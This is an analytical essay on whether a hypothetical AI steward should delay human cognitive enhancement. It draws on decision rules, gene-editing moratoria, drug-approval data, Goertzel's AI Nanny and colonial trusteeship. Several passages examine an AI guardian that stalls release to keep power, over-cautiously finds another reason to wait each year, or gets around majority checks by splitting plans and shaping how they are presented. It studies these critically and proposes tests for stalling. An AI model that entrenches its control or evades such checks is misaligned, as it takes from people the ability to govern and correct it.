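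Sunstein thinks it makes no sense to make a huge investment to guard against a one-in-a-billion chance of harm unless the harm would be truly catastrophic, which is the difficult case.

People could agree to ignore any probability below some limit, but then somebody can get a large risk ignored by dividing it into smaller ones. A 7% chance of foreclosure over fifty years is only about one in 700 each year. If people ignored anything below one in 500, they could approve each year's delay separately and never consider the 7%. To prevent this, they would have to apply the limit to the whole delay, including any extensions they could foresee.

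Neither danger is tiny in the fifty-year case, so expected value is still usable. The objection is strongest against a steward that has built good defences and keeps pointing to the small risk that remains.

### Would people choose to be less intelligent?

Some opposition to enhancement may come from a preference for things as they are. Bostrom and Ord's *Reversal Test* describes an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When researchers described the options by how many people would be saved, 72% of subjects preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When researchers described the same options to other subjects by how many would die, only 22% preferred the certain option.

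Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test to detect status quo bias, and TsviBT applies it to human safety. Anyone who thinks that raising and lowering intelligence would both be bad has to explain why the present level is best. Evolution may explain why hearts are the right size for our bodies, but it did not shape our brains for modern life.

A steward that intends to release the treatment can pass the reversal test easily, because it claims only that raising intelligence will be safer later, not that present intelligence is ideal. The test counts against a permanent refusal but is much less useful for deciding when to release the treatment. Bostrom and Ord also admit that the test gives a less definite answer for very large changes, because the best level of intelligence is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. It therefore supports mild enhancement more strongly than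 the treatment in the fifty-year case. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (Clarke, 2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlooked one way of meeting its burden of proof.

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test takes risk into account. Suppose a poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and scientists offset it with a permanent enhancement. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than before. They think it would be absurd to put more poison in the water to prevent this. If so, people should also welcome the enhancement where there was never any poison.

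The test can be adapted to the steward's treatment. Suppose the poison did much more damage, so that its disappearance would turn everyone into a genius and bring a one-in-a-hundred risk of catastrophe. Some people might agree that the steward should keep poisoning people for fifty years while it builds defences, and this is less obviously absurd than in the original case. Anyone who disagrees should explain why withholding the treatment for fifty years is better, since the results would be much the same. They could answer, on grounds unrelated to safety, that poisoning people violates their rights in a way that withholding a treatment does not.

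### A rule that favours innovation

The futurist Max More wrote *The Proactionary Principle* as a rival to the precautionary principle after a 2004 Extropy Institute summit. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. They must count lost opportunities as well as dangers, and should consider restrictions only if the possible harm is both severe and reasonably probable. The principle also gives proven threats to health priority over hypothetical ones.

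Under this rule, the steward must release medical treatments at once, because disease is a proven threat. It must also justify withholding strong enhancement, and "somebody might misuse it" would not be enough. If it could show that the risk of extinction was 1%, the result would be less clear, because extinction is as severe as any harm could be, but people may disagree about whether 1% is a significant probability.

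Some parts of More's rule even favour delay. It ranks immediate threats above distant ones, and a catastrophe might come soon after release, whereas foreclosure would take decades. Much of his optimism also depends on learning by trial and repairing the damage afterwards, which is impossible if nobody survives. The rule also gives priority to irreversible harms, but this favours neither choice, since both harms may be irreversible.

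The revised version of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) adds that every decision needs a trigger for reviewing it once conditions may have changed. The steward could accept this without giving up its case for delay. More's rule therefore creates a presumption in favour of enhancement that a steward with good evidence could overcome.

### Is permanent custody as bad as extinction?

A precaution is easiest to defend when its worst outcome is mild. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon compares the mistake of spending money on unnecessary climate precautions with the mistake of failing to prevent a catastrophe that makes survival very difficult. She concludes that people should take the precautions even if nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is. In the fifty-year case, a mistaken precaution could permanently deprive people of parity, so whether her conclusion applies depends on how bad that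 loss would be.

Extinction is probably far worse, because it would take everything from everyone, while people in custody could still have friends, children, work they enjoyed and more than a thousand years of healthy life. Unlike extinction, custody might also prove temporary. A steward could change its policy after ten thousand years, or people could find an unforeseen way back to parity.

The case for treating custody as comparably bad depends partly on what enhanced life would be like. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to our level. They could not have foreseen literature, humour or science. If a kind guardian had kept them as they were, they might have lived contentedly but missed nearly everything we value most. Permanent custody could be as great a loss for us, though nobody can know whether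 another increase in intelligence would bring as much.

McKinnon also argues, on grounds of fairness to later generations, that people should not impose on their descendants conditions that they themselves could not accept and that would make justice impossible. Someone who thinks domination is unjust even under a kind master could apply this argument to custody. Everyone born after foreclosure would lack the choice that the people who voted for the delay had.

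If a faction captured the steward, custody could also turn into servitude worse than extinction. But enhanced people might also capture the steward after an early release. If people think both dangers are realistic, maximin doesn't favor either choice, because both have the same worst case.

One way to quantify how bad permanent custody is compared with extinction is to ask what risk of extinction people would accept to escape it. Someone who would accept a risk of at most 10% thinks custody is a tenth as bad as extinction. The steward estimates that the delay cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.9 percentage points. Leaving aside other losses, expected value favours delay only if that reduction is larger than the added chance of permanent custody multiplied by how bad custody is relative to extinction.

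If the chance of foreclosure is nearly 9%, as in the earlier illustration, delay is worthwhile only if custody is less than about a tenth as bad as extinction. If the chance is 3%, custody can be up to 30% as bad. If custody is as bad as extinction, the chance must be below 0.9%. These figures count only the custody that delay would cause. If the treatment would never have brought parity, withholding it forecloses nothing, and the case for waiting is much stronger.

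The table shows how the rules apply to the fifty-year case, assuming that the steward supplies medicine.

| Rule | If permanent custody is a small loss | If it is as bad as extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak version | No verdict | No verdict |
| Strong version | Delay until somebody proves safety | No verdict, because it forbids both |
| Gardiner's maximin | Refusal, or delay if the later risk is too remote to count | No verdict, because delay guarantees no acceptable minimum |
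| Minimax regret | Delay | Release |
| Steel's version | Delay, if no milder measure is enough | A shorter delay or milder measures |
| Expected value | Delay | Release, unless the chance of foreclosure is below 0.9% |
| Reversal test | Against refusal, but no verdict on timing | Against refusal, but no verdict on timing |
| Proactionary principle | Release, unless the steward proves its case | Release, with a heavier burden on the steward |

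No experiment can determine how bad custody would be, and the steward should not decide this alone, because a low estimate would justify extending its power. People will disagree, and their answers may change during the delay. Those who remember governing themselves might accept a 10% risk of extinction to avoid permanent custody, while their grandchildren, who have only lived under custody, might accept none. The steward should therefore ask people how bad they think custody would be before the delay begins and keep asking during it, and it should not treat growing contentment as proof that the first generation was wrong.

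## Which ways of pacing enhancement reduce both kinds of loss?

A steward could compromise between releasing all treatments today and withholding them for fifty years by releasing some treatments before others, or by enhancing some people before others. The table compares seven such schedules.

| Schedule | What it lowers | What people still lose | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine first | Deaths during the delay | Strong enhancement and the chance of parity | The steward treats brain repair as enhancement, or people stop asking for more |
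| Reversible changes before permanent ones | Lasting harm from a bad treatment | Gains that only permanent changes bring | An altered person refuses to change back |
| Small steps with observation between them | Surprises from the treatment itself | Time, especially with embryo methods | Rare or slow harms stay hidden between steps |
| Volunteers or a trusted group first | The number of possible wrongdoers | Equality between people | The group captures the steward or blocks wider access |
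| Defences before access | Damage from an attack | Years of self-government | Nobody but the steward can judge the defences |
| Better collective judgement before individual power | Bad decisions about release | Time, with no clear end | People borrow their judgement from the steward |
| Moral enhancement first | Malice | The freedom to gain intelligence without moral treatment | The treatment fails on the few people who matter most |

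Medicine should come first in any schedule, because withholding it causes most of the deaths and gives hardly any protection. The other six involve harder choices.

### Reversible changes and small steps

A drug that wears off is safer to try than a permanent change to the brain. Even heritable edits may be reversible. *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026) reports that the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that new molecular ways of reversing such edits undermine the long-standing ethical ban on making them.

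Reversing a treatment does not undo what people did while they were enhanced, so somebody who designed a weapon would still have the design. A person whose values had changed might also refuse to change back. A treatment that wore off unless renewed would avoid the problem of refusal, and volunteers could then judge what they had thought and done by their old values. But if the steward controlled the renewals, it could end anyone's enhancement at will, so temporary treatments are better for trials than for reaching parity.

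Small steps help most against unintended changes to the mind, but they can be very slow. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* guessed that embryo methods would take roughly fifty years to raise IQ by even 20 or 30 points, because one lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood in good health before a second, more heavily modified one. TsviBT replied that the technology might take only five to ten years with $200 million to $1 billion of funding, though the children would still have to grow up. If the commenter is right, a steward that waited fifty years before taking the first step would not finish for a century, which is a reason to start slow methods early.

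### Defences and better judgement first

Building defences deals with the danger directly, but people need to know when the defences are good enough. In the earlier example of eight attempts a year, defences would have to let through no more than one attempt in 40,000. To be 95% sure of this, people would need the defences to stop about 120,000 realistic mock attacks in a row.

The standard for defences is much lower if fewer people have the treatment. Suppose only enhanced people could build the weapon, and 100 million of them had the treatment for five years. At the same rate of malice, they would together make half an attempt on average. Defences that stopped 49 attempts in 50 would keep the risk of a successful attack to one in a hundred, and about 150 failed mock attacks would be enough to show that the defences were that good. The steward could therefore widen access as tests showed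 that the defences were good enough for more people, without waiting until they were good enough for everybody.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, argues for improving collective judgement first. It concerns rapid AI-driven progress and recommends that tools for reasoning, negotiation and advice be widely used before that progress begins. If the past century's events had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that deciding within 24 hours would probably have been far riskier.

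Enhancement could cause similar trouble if it sped up research more than politics, so improving a society's judgement is worthwhile at every stage. But better judgement is a poor test for when to end a stage, because nobody can say when it is good enough. A steward that made it a condition of release could delay for ever. If the steward also supplied the tools for improving judgement, people might only become better at agreeing with the steward.

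### Gordon and Ragonese's proposal

Gordon and Ragonese, like Fenton, warn that delaying cognitive enhancement would also delay moral enhancement, because cognitively enhanced researchers could develop moral enhancement sooner. They call the result a "spinning wheel of delays".

One proposed policy has two stages. It is meant to account for both the danger of mass destruction and the losses from delaying cognitive progress, without delaying moral enhancement unnecessarily. In the first stage, only researchers trying to develop moral enhancement would receive new cognitive enhancements, under careful regulation. Funding would favour the enhancements that would most help this research, such as better memory or concentration.

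The second stage would begin only once the researchers produced a safe and effective moral enhancement, which anyone could then have. Governments would encourage people to take it but not force them, because compulsory treatment would violate their control over their own bodies. Cognitive enhancement would also become available to the public, but only to people who had already volunteered for moral enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese expect this rule to attract some people who would otherwise have no interest in moral enhancement.

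One objection is that a researcher might be malicious. Gordon and Ragonese reply that a small, carefully chosen group is very unlikely to include someone who wants to destroy humanity. Psychologists would also screen candidates for extreme traits, though not for ordinary moral faults. Even without screening, 10,000 researchers would make one attempt in 100,000 years at the earlier rate of one attempt a year per billion people.

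The treatment might also leak to the public through accident or error. Gordon and Ragonese accept this risk because they think humanity faces greater risks without moral enhancement. Their argument is weaker if a steward already guards against those greater risks, although a steward could also make leaks less likely.

Another objection is that science depends on teams, so making individuals cleverer may achieve little. One reply is that people with better memory and focus do their own part of the work better and are better at checking their colleagues' work.

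If a steward developed the moral treatment itself, the first enhanced people would be more useful as independent checkers of both the treatment and the steward's estimate of the risk.

The condition for starting the second stage is a bigger problem, because a trial could show that volunteers had become kinder on average, but not that the treatment had removed malice from the one person in a billion who might attack civilisation. If regulators demanded that proof, the second stage would never begin, and cognitive enhancement would stay restricted indefinitely. If they accepted kinder behaviour instead, they would release the treatment without knowing whether it prevented the disaster the rule was meant to prevent.

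### Does restricted access create new masters?

Gordon and Ragonese also consider inequality. They cite Bostrom and Roache's warning that a cognitively enhanced elite could gain a great deal of power, and Sparrow's worry that morally enhanced people might have too much influence over political decisions. They reply that the first stage is less open to Bostrom and Roache's objection because it restricts enhancement to a minority. This is unconvincing, since an enhanced minority is what worried Bostrom and Roache. Gordon and Ragonese's better reply is that some inequality may be less bad than the dangers enhancement could help prevent.

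Restricting access to enhancement can lead to domination in two ways. The enhanced group might gain power over everyone else, and the steward would gain power over the group by choosing its members. If the steward chose people who already agreed with it, their approval of its decisions would be worthless.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* argues for open access partly because selecting who gets a method would cause conflict. TsviBT thinks this is a reason against selection even where withholding the method would be morally right. TsviBT also argues that whoever develops an effective method has a strong duty to share it, though not an absolute duty to share it immediately. TsviBT expects equal access to genetic methods only "in the medium-term", after the expensive early development.

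These reasons are compatible with a short restricted stage but not with a permanent elite. A lottery would make such a stage fairer. Anyone could apply, human psychologists would exclude only people with extreme traits, and participants would be drawn at random from the rest. The enhanced group should also have no veto over the next stage, because its members would benefit from keeping their advantage.

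A lottery would also help researchers study value drift, because they could compare winners with applicants who lost. With 10,000 people in each group, they could reliably detect a shift of about two percentage points in a moral or political opinion. They would still have to decide whether the shift was an improvement.

### Two moratoria on gene-edited babies

Scientists have already tried to delay heritable genome editing by agreement. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to create gene-edited children before anyone knew it was safe. Three years later, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had created two. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that China then changed its law and that the researcher spent three years in jail.

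In March 2019, eighteen researchers from seven countries called for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing. According to Science News' *Geneticists push for a 5-year global ban on gene-edited babies*, it would be voluntary and last about five years, and laboratory research could continue as long as nobody used edited embryos to start a pregnancy. MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) reports that a country could end its own delay by announcing its plans, consulting other countries and making sure that its people broadly agreed.

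The researchers gave no calculation for the moratorium's length, saying only that five years "might be appropriate". The proposal also drew support from people who disagreed about what should follow it. The lead author, Eric Lander, stressed that a moratorium was not the goal in itself, but the Center for Genetics and Society backed it in *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum*, believing that careful discussion would lead to a permanent ban.

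The five years would have ended in March 2024. In May 2025, three organisations in gene and cell therapy called for another ten years (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They said the technology was unsafe, the rules were inadequate and there was no ethical consensus. They also wanted stronger legal bans and no funding or academic rewards for scientists who went ahead anyway.

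Six months later, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) set out conditions for ending the moratorium: strong governance, a compelling medical need and proof of safety over several generations, including data from non-human primates. Even then, ethical concerns would remain. Monkeys take several years to reach breeding age, so the primate studies alone could last ten years or longer.

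*Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, August 2026) again opposed heritable editing for "at least the next 10 years". Hunt leads one of the three organisations behind the May 2025 call. The new statement moved the earliest end of the delay from May 2035 to August 2036. If supporters keep restarting the ten-year period, the delay will never end.

They do have evidence that the technology isn't ready. A June 2026 entry on ISCT's news page reports that a precise form of editing had fixed some mutations in human embryos and created others. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that researchers cannot check every cell of an embryo without destroying it. A rule that required such a check would therefore be a permanent ban unless somebody invented a new method.

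The delay also does patients fairly little harm. If both parents carry the gene for cystic fibrosis, each conception has a 75% chance of producing a child without the disease, and doctors can test embryos to find an unaffected one. Cases where every embryo would inherit a disorder are very rare. Because these patients have a good alternative, a long delay is easier to defend for them than for people who want parity with a steward, who have no alternative.

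The debate over heritable gene editing is still open. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew its guidance on the practice in 2025, and a wider consultation began there in October 2026. Wits University reports that no country has a law explicitly permitting it. In *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026), Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson call for scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight.

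A human moratorium differs from a steward's control in how it can be enforced. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the 2025 call has no legal force. Critics quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* doubted that a moratorium would have stopped He Jiankui, who worked secretly and against a clear consensus. A steward that controlled the laboratories could have stopped him. But scientists, start-ups and courts can challenge a human moratorium that lasts too long, whereas a steward could ignore them.

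### Slow and fast drug approval

Drug approval shows the effects of delay and haste more clearly. From 1992, US law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies fees in return for faster decisions. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, by Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, estimates that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. It puts the loss from drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons at 56,000 years, as an extreme upper limit. By these estimates, the gain was at least three times the loss. However, the paper converts economic benefits into years of life rather than counting survivors, and its figure for harm leaves out dangerous drugs that stayed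 on sale.

Critics of slow approval offer more dramatic figures with weaker support. Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* repeats an estimate that about 30,000 Americans died because the United States approved beta blockers, a type of heart drug, three years after Britain. HealthWorks Collective's *How many melanoma patients did FDA kill* calculates that 1,095 people with skin cancer died a year early during a 219-day review. It assumes that all eligible patients would have received the drug immediately and done as well as those in the trial. Both examples concern drugs that turned out to work, so they leave out the patients whom reviews protect from bad drugs.

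Deadlines can cause harm even if faster approval is beneficial overall. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that FDA approvals piled up just before deadlines, and that these drugs had more safety problems later. In an earlier study by the Harvard group, reported by the trade publication MM+M, serious problems followed for 14% of 97 drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, compared with 3% of 216 others. The FDA replied that its own figures showed no statistically significant difference in withdrawals, but the researchers rechecked their results and stood by them, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. A steward that promised to release enhancement on a fixed date might likewise rush its last checks. It would be safer to set a date for a public decision and a separate condition for release.

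Some harms appear only after release. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them, mostly by adding warnings, and two left the market for safety reasons. Half of the first actions came within 2.2 years and three-quarters within 3.8 years. The study did not compare these drugs with ones given ordinary approval, so it cannot show how much harm early approval caused. But it suggests that a pause of only a few months between stages would miss most problems.

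The right amount of caution also depends on how badly people need the treatment. Drug trials usually accept a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. Montazerhodjat and Lo, in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated that the best threshold for pancreatic cancer, which was deadly and had no effective treatment, was 27.9%. For less deadly conditions such as prostate cancer, they found 2.5% too lenient. By the same reasoning, a steward should accept much weaker evidence for a dementia cure than for strong enhancement in healthy people.

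A delay may also include checks that have little to do with its stated purpose. Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* describes a free-market group's claim that much of the approval time goes to testing whether drugs work rather than whether they are safe. The group wants less regulation, so its figures should be treated with caution, but the distinction matters because a security delay should include only checks that bear on security.

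The drug figures don't show that a steward should hurry. The FDA can withdraw a bad drug, and most of the harm falls on the people who took it, but a steward's mistake could kill everyone. If eight billion people have 40 years left on average, a 1% chance of killing them all is an expected loss of 3.2 billion years of life, more than 10,000 times the largest estimated gain from faster drug review. Outsiders can also check the FDA's record, as the argument over deadlines showed. Yet even the FDA's evidence about its own policies is too poor to get a drug approved, as NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* remarks.

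### A fifteen-year schedule for the fifty-year case

In the fifty-year case, the steward could release all medicine at once and offer strong enhancement in stages. The illustrative schedule below assumes that the risk of misuse is proportional to the number of enhanced people. If enhancing eight billion people carries a risk of one in a hundred, enhancing 10,000 carries a risk of one in 80 million.

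| Years from now | People with strong enhancement | Risk of catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 10,000 | 1 in 80 million |
| 5 to 10 | 1 million | 1 in 800,000 |
| 10 to 15 | 100 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| After 15 | Everyone who wants it | 1 in 200 |

The last figure allows for fifteen years of better defences at the steward's own rate of progress, while the others assume no improvement.

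A lottery would choose the first group, who would take a temporary version of the treatment if one existed. They would need laboratories that the steward could not switch off, so that they could check the steward's defences and its estimate of the risk. Everyone else would keep up reserved practice in the skills needed to follow the first group's arguments. Before each expansion, researchers would compare the enhanced people's values with those of people who lost the lottery, and the defences would have to withstand enough mock attacks to justify the size of the next group. If a test failed, access would stay at its present level while people looked for the cause.

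The table compares the schedule with the two extremes, showing expected loss as a percentage of the value of a safe, enhanced future. It keeps the earlier assumptions that the steward supplies medicine, enhancement makes life 10% better, and permanent custody is a tenth as bad as extinction. The chance of foreclosure is 9% over fifty years, or about 2.8% over fifteen if the yearly chance is constant. In the last column, future generations count for so much that the years of waiting hardly matter in themselves.

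| Policy | Loss to people alive today | Loss counting all future generations |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Wait fifty years | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Fifteen-year schedule | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| The same, if enhanced people double the rate at which defences improve after year five | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Fifteen years is a compromise. Without help from the enhanced group, general release would be best after about 13 years for people alive today, or after about 20 counting all future generations. The group may never provide the help assumed in the last row, since a steward far more capable than the group might learn little from it. The group would still be valuable as a check on the steward.

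The advantage is modest and depends on the assumptions. If enhancement made life twice as good, releasing it immediately would be slightly better for people alive today. The misuse figures would also be far too low if one enhanced person discovered and published a recipe for ruin, because the number of people able to use it would no longer depend on the size of the group. The early groups might therefore have to accept limits on weapons research. These limits would apply only to what a few people could study, while the fifty-year delay would cap everyone's intelligence.

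## How could people tell a principled delay from endless stalling?

A staged schedule stops whenever a test fails, so a steward could stall by reporting one failure after another. It might do this to stay in charge, or because each year it sincerely wants to stay safe for one more year.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposes a guardian that would eventually leave. It would be an AI about as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would protect people from dangerous technology while they worked out how to bring about a good Singularity, the point at which AI far beyond human intelligence transforms the world. Goertzel would give this "AI Nanny" goals including the following:

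- keep its original goals;
- avoid increasing its own intelligence rapidly;
- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food and housing;
- prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals;
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
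- stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misunderstood its goals.

Goertzel's argument has four factual premises: halting technology isn't feasible, technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, people are getting worse at keeping watch over it, and an AI nanny would be easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good Singularity. His fifth premise is a value judgement, that a permanent or very long limit on new technology is undesirable. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then goes away.

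The plan for the nanny to give up power after 200 years is less firm than it looks. Goertzel admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. If people still had not solved the hard problems by then, he suggests they might launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a better condition for ending its rule. If they solved the problems after only 20 years, they would still have to wait the other 180, which he thinks they could bear because nobody would be dying in the meantime. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever. Since the nanny hands control to a more intelligent AI, none of its goals requires people ever to reach parity.

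In the forum discussion under Althaus's *LINK* (2011), the commenter jimrandomh pointed out that two of the nanny AI's goals conflict. A more intelligent AI is itself a threatening technology, and preparing one to take over would require research and prototypes that the nanny is supposed to stop. Carl Shulman replied that the rule should probably cover only unauthorised or unsupervised progress. That removes the contradiction, but if the nanny does the authorising, it can still delay its successor indefinitely.

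The same rule would apply to strong enhancement. People who could overrule the nanny would threaten its ability to pursue its goals, so a nanny that followed the rule literally would have to keep people from becoming its equals for as long as it governed. A steward should therefore count only dangers to people as grounds for delay, never dangers to its own position.

The safeguard about majorities is also easy to get around. As jimrandomh pointed out, whether people object to a plan depends partly on how it is presented. An AI could split an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces, and most people might come to trust it so much that they objected to nothing. According to a summary on GreaterWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon have a more basic objection. They think making an AI nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making a fully friendly AI. If they are right,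 people who are unsure whether their AI nanny is friendly should be just as unsure whether it will leave.

### Why good intentions are not enough

Suppose two stewards each promise a fifty-year delay, one intending to release the treatment afterwards and the other to keep control forever. In the fiftieth year, both say the defences need ten more years and publish thousands of pages of evidence that no unenhanced person can follow. The honest steward may well be right, but nobody can tell which steward is honest by reading their reasons. This is even harder if long reliance on the stewards has weakened people's ability to judge.

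Goertzel expects power to tempt an AI less than it tempts a human ruler. He considers "power corrupts" a fact about human psychology, and sees no reason why an AI designed to pursue certain goals would turn greedy. But an unselfish steward could still stall, because some risk always remains. If it cared much more about preventing catastrophes than about what people lost by waiting, it would always have a reason to wait another year. People therefore need tests of a steward's behavior that would catch excessive caution as well as ambition.

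### Rulers who promised to leave

Colonial rulers also claimed to govern people for their own good until they were ready to govern themselves. In *On Liberty*, Mill defended despotism over peoples he called barbarians, provided it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. He worked for the East India Company, which ruled much of India, and his critics consider him an apologist for empire.

According to Chiu and Taylor in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, Mill's exception made a despot's rule legitimate only if it brought about its own end. The ruler had to establish peace and habits of steady work, then replace personal commands with general laws. Peasants who held land securely at a fixed rent would learn to plan and save. The ruler should also invite the people's representatives to give advice and encourage the people to resist local tyrants, so that they would eventually have the institutions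 and habits of self-government.

People can look at whether a steward helps them practise checking and contradicting it, as one that intended to leave would. A ruler who meant to stay in power might well build roads and schools, but would be much less likely to teach subjects how to resist tyranny.

British rule in India shows how a steward can cause delay by misunderstanding the people in its care. Officials wanted to give farmers secure terms, but in Bengal they mistook hereditary rent collectors for landowners and made them landlords, with results Mill considered disastrous. It was 1871 before he reported a decision to give farmers in the northern provinces permanent tenure at fixed rents. Mill blamed the early mistakes on how hard ordinary minds find it to imagine a society very different from their own. A steward that had never been human might make similar mistakes about what people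 needed before they could govern themselves.

Mill had no good explanation for why a despot would step down. Chiu and Taylor find part of the answer in competition. A king struggling against his nobles may give his subjects more power to win their support, and Kant thought that rivalry between states would have a similar effect. For colonies, Mill relied on the conscience of the ruling nation and on professional officials who supposedly had no interests except those of the governed, even though he did not trust husbands with arbitrary power over their wives. If a steward had no rivals, people would likewise have to rely on its conscience.

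After the Second World War, governments wrote the promise to leave into international law. Article 73 of the United Nations Charter describes the duty of states that govern such territories as a "sacred trust". For territories under international trusteeship, Article 76 sets the goal of "progressive development towards self-government or independence", as suits each territory's circumstances and its people's freely expressed wishes. Article 76 sets no date and no test for deciding when a people has developed enough.

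The Charter provided for stronger outside checks. The United Nations set up a Trusteeship Council in which states that administered trust territories had only half the seats. The council could hear petitions from the inhabitants and send visitors, and it wrote a questionnaire that each administering state had to answer every year. But those states wrote the answers themselves, and visits could take place only at times they agreed to.

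The Charter also made an exception for security. Territories designated strategic came under the Security Council, which was to use the Trusteeship Council's help "without prejudice to security considerations". Only one of the eleven trust territories, the Pacific islands administered by the United States, was strategic. Trusteeship had ended in the other ten by 1975, but Palau, the last of those islands under trusteeship, did not become independent until 1994. This is only one case, and Palau's own voters held up the final agreement, but it is consistent with the worry that a security reason is harder to challenge than any other.

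In December 1960 the UN General Assembly went much further. It declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence", and called for immediate steps to transfer all powers to dependent peoples "without any conditions or reservations".

A steward should never use a decline in people's abilities under its care as a reason to extend a delay. A colonial government ran the schools and also judged whether people had enough education to govern themselves, so the worse it taught them, the longer it could stay. A steward would be in the same position if it made release depend on people's wisdom or skill, because decades of its care might weaken both. Its conditions for release should concern the danger itself, such as whether the defences work.

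A steward can accept the declaration's rule about unreadiness and still delay enhancement until a security condition is met. If a newly independent country governs itself badly, most of the harm falls on its own people and neighbours, whereas one mistaken release of enhancement might kill everyone. The rule and the condition are hardest to reconcile when the risk is value drift, because "your values might change for the worse" can easily become another way of saying that people are not ready.

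### Expiry dates and open-ended conditions

An obvious remedy is to make the steward's power expire unless somebody renews it. Richard Kennaway doubted this in a comment on Althaus's post. Britain introduced its present income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure, and it still expires every year unless Parliament renews it, which Parliament does each time.

Emergency powers can also outlast their original deadlines. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have kept renewing the one declared over Iran in 1979. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, at first for twelve days. Parliament extended it six times, and when it ended in 2017, a new law moved several of its powers into ordinary law.

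Bosnia and Herzegovina allows a comparison between a power with an end date and one without. The agreement that ended the 1992–1995 war created a High Representative, a foreign official who can impose laws and dismiss public officials, according to Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026). The governments that supervise the office expected to close it in June 2008. That February they replaced the date with conditions, according to Agence Europe's *International community no longer sets date but conditions for closure of Office* (2008). The change should "focus domestic minds on delivering the required results", according to a statement to the OSCE, a European security organisation.

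The office, known as the OHR, is still open more than eighteen years later. Its listed requirements for closing are five objectives, such as dividing public property between levels of government, and two further conditions. One condition is that the supervising board must assess the country's situation positively, so the board could keep the office open even if Bosnian politicians met every other requirement. When the High Representative announced his departure in May 2026, the OHR (2026) said that its work "remains essential". By late October an acting High Representative was in charge, according to Sarajevo Times' *Bosnia and Herzegovina before the UN Security Council on October 30* (2026).

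This may not be stalling. The OHR blames disagreement among the main Bosnian parties, and they do disagree. But an outsider who knows only that the office has stayed open cannot tell whether the country still needs it or the supervisors are reluctant to give up power. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes the same division among governments. Russia and China want the office closed, while Western members of the Security Council have traditionally opposed any closing date that ignores the conditions. Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026) reports that the British peer Christopher Geidt has proposed appointing one last High Representative with a single task and a clear deadline.

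The mandate of the European peacekeeping force in the same country lasts only a year at a time. The Security Council renewed it unanimously on 30 October 2026, according to Sarajevo Times' *EUFOR Mandate in BiH unanimously extended for the next 12 Months* (2026). Renewal has become routine. Security Council Report's *What's In Blue* (2025) notes that the council has apparently stopped inviting anyone to brief it at its renewal debates since 2021.

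Yet even a routine renewal gives some information. Russia or China could have ended the force's mandate with a veto, but both voted to keep it. Their votes show that they accept the force, whereas the High Representative's office has continued despite their objections. An expiry date is therefore useful if the people harmed by a delay can refuse to renew the delay, but it would achieve almost nothing if the steward could renew its own power.

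### Seven tests for a steward

The table applies seven tests to the steward's fifty-year proposal and to the AI Nanny. The last column shows what would satisfy each test.

| Test | Fifty-year proposal | AI Nanny | What would satisfy the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named threat | Misuse by a few brilliant people | Any technology that threatens its work | A specific list of dangers to people |
| Release conditions fixed in advance | None | None | A set number of mock attacks defeated before each stage |
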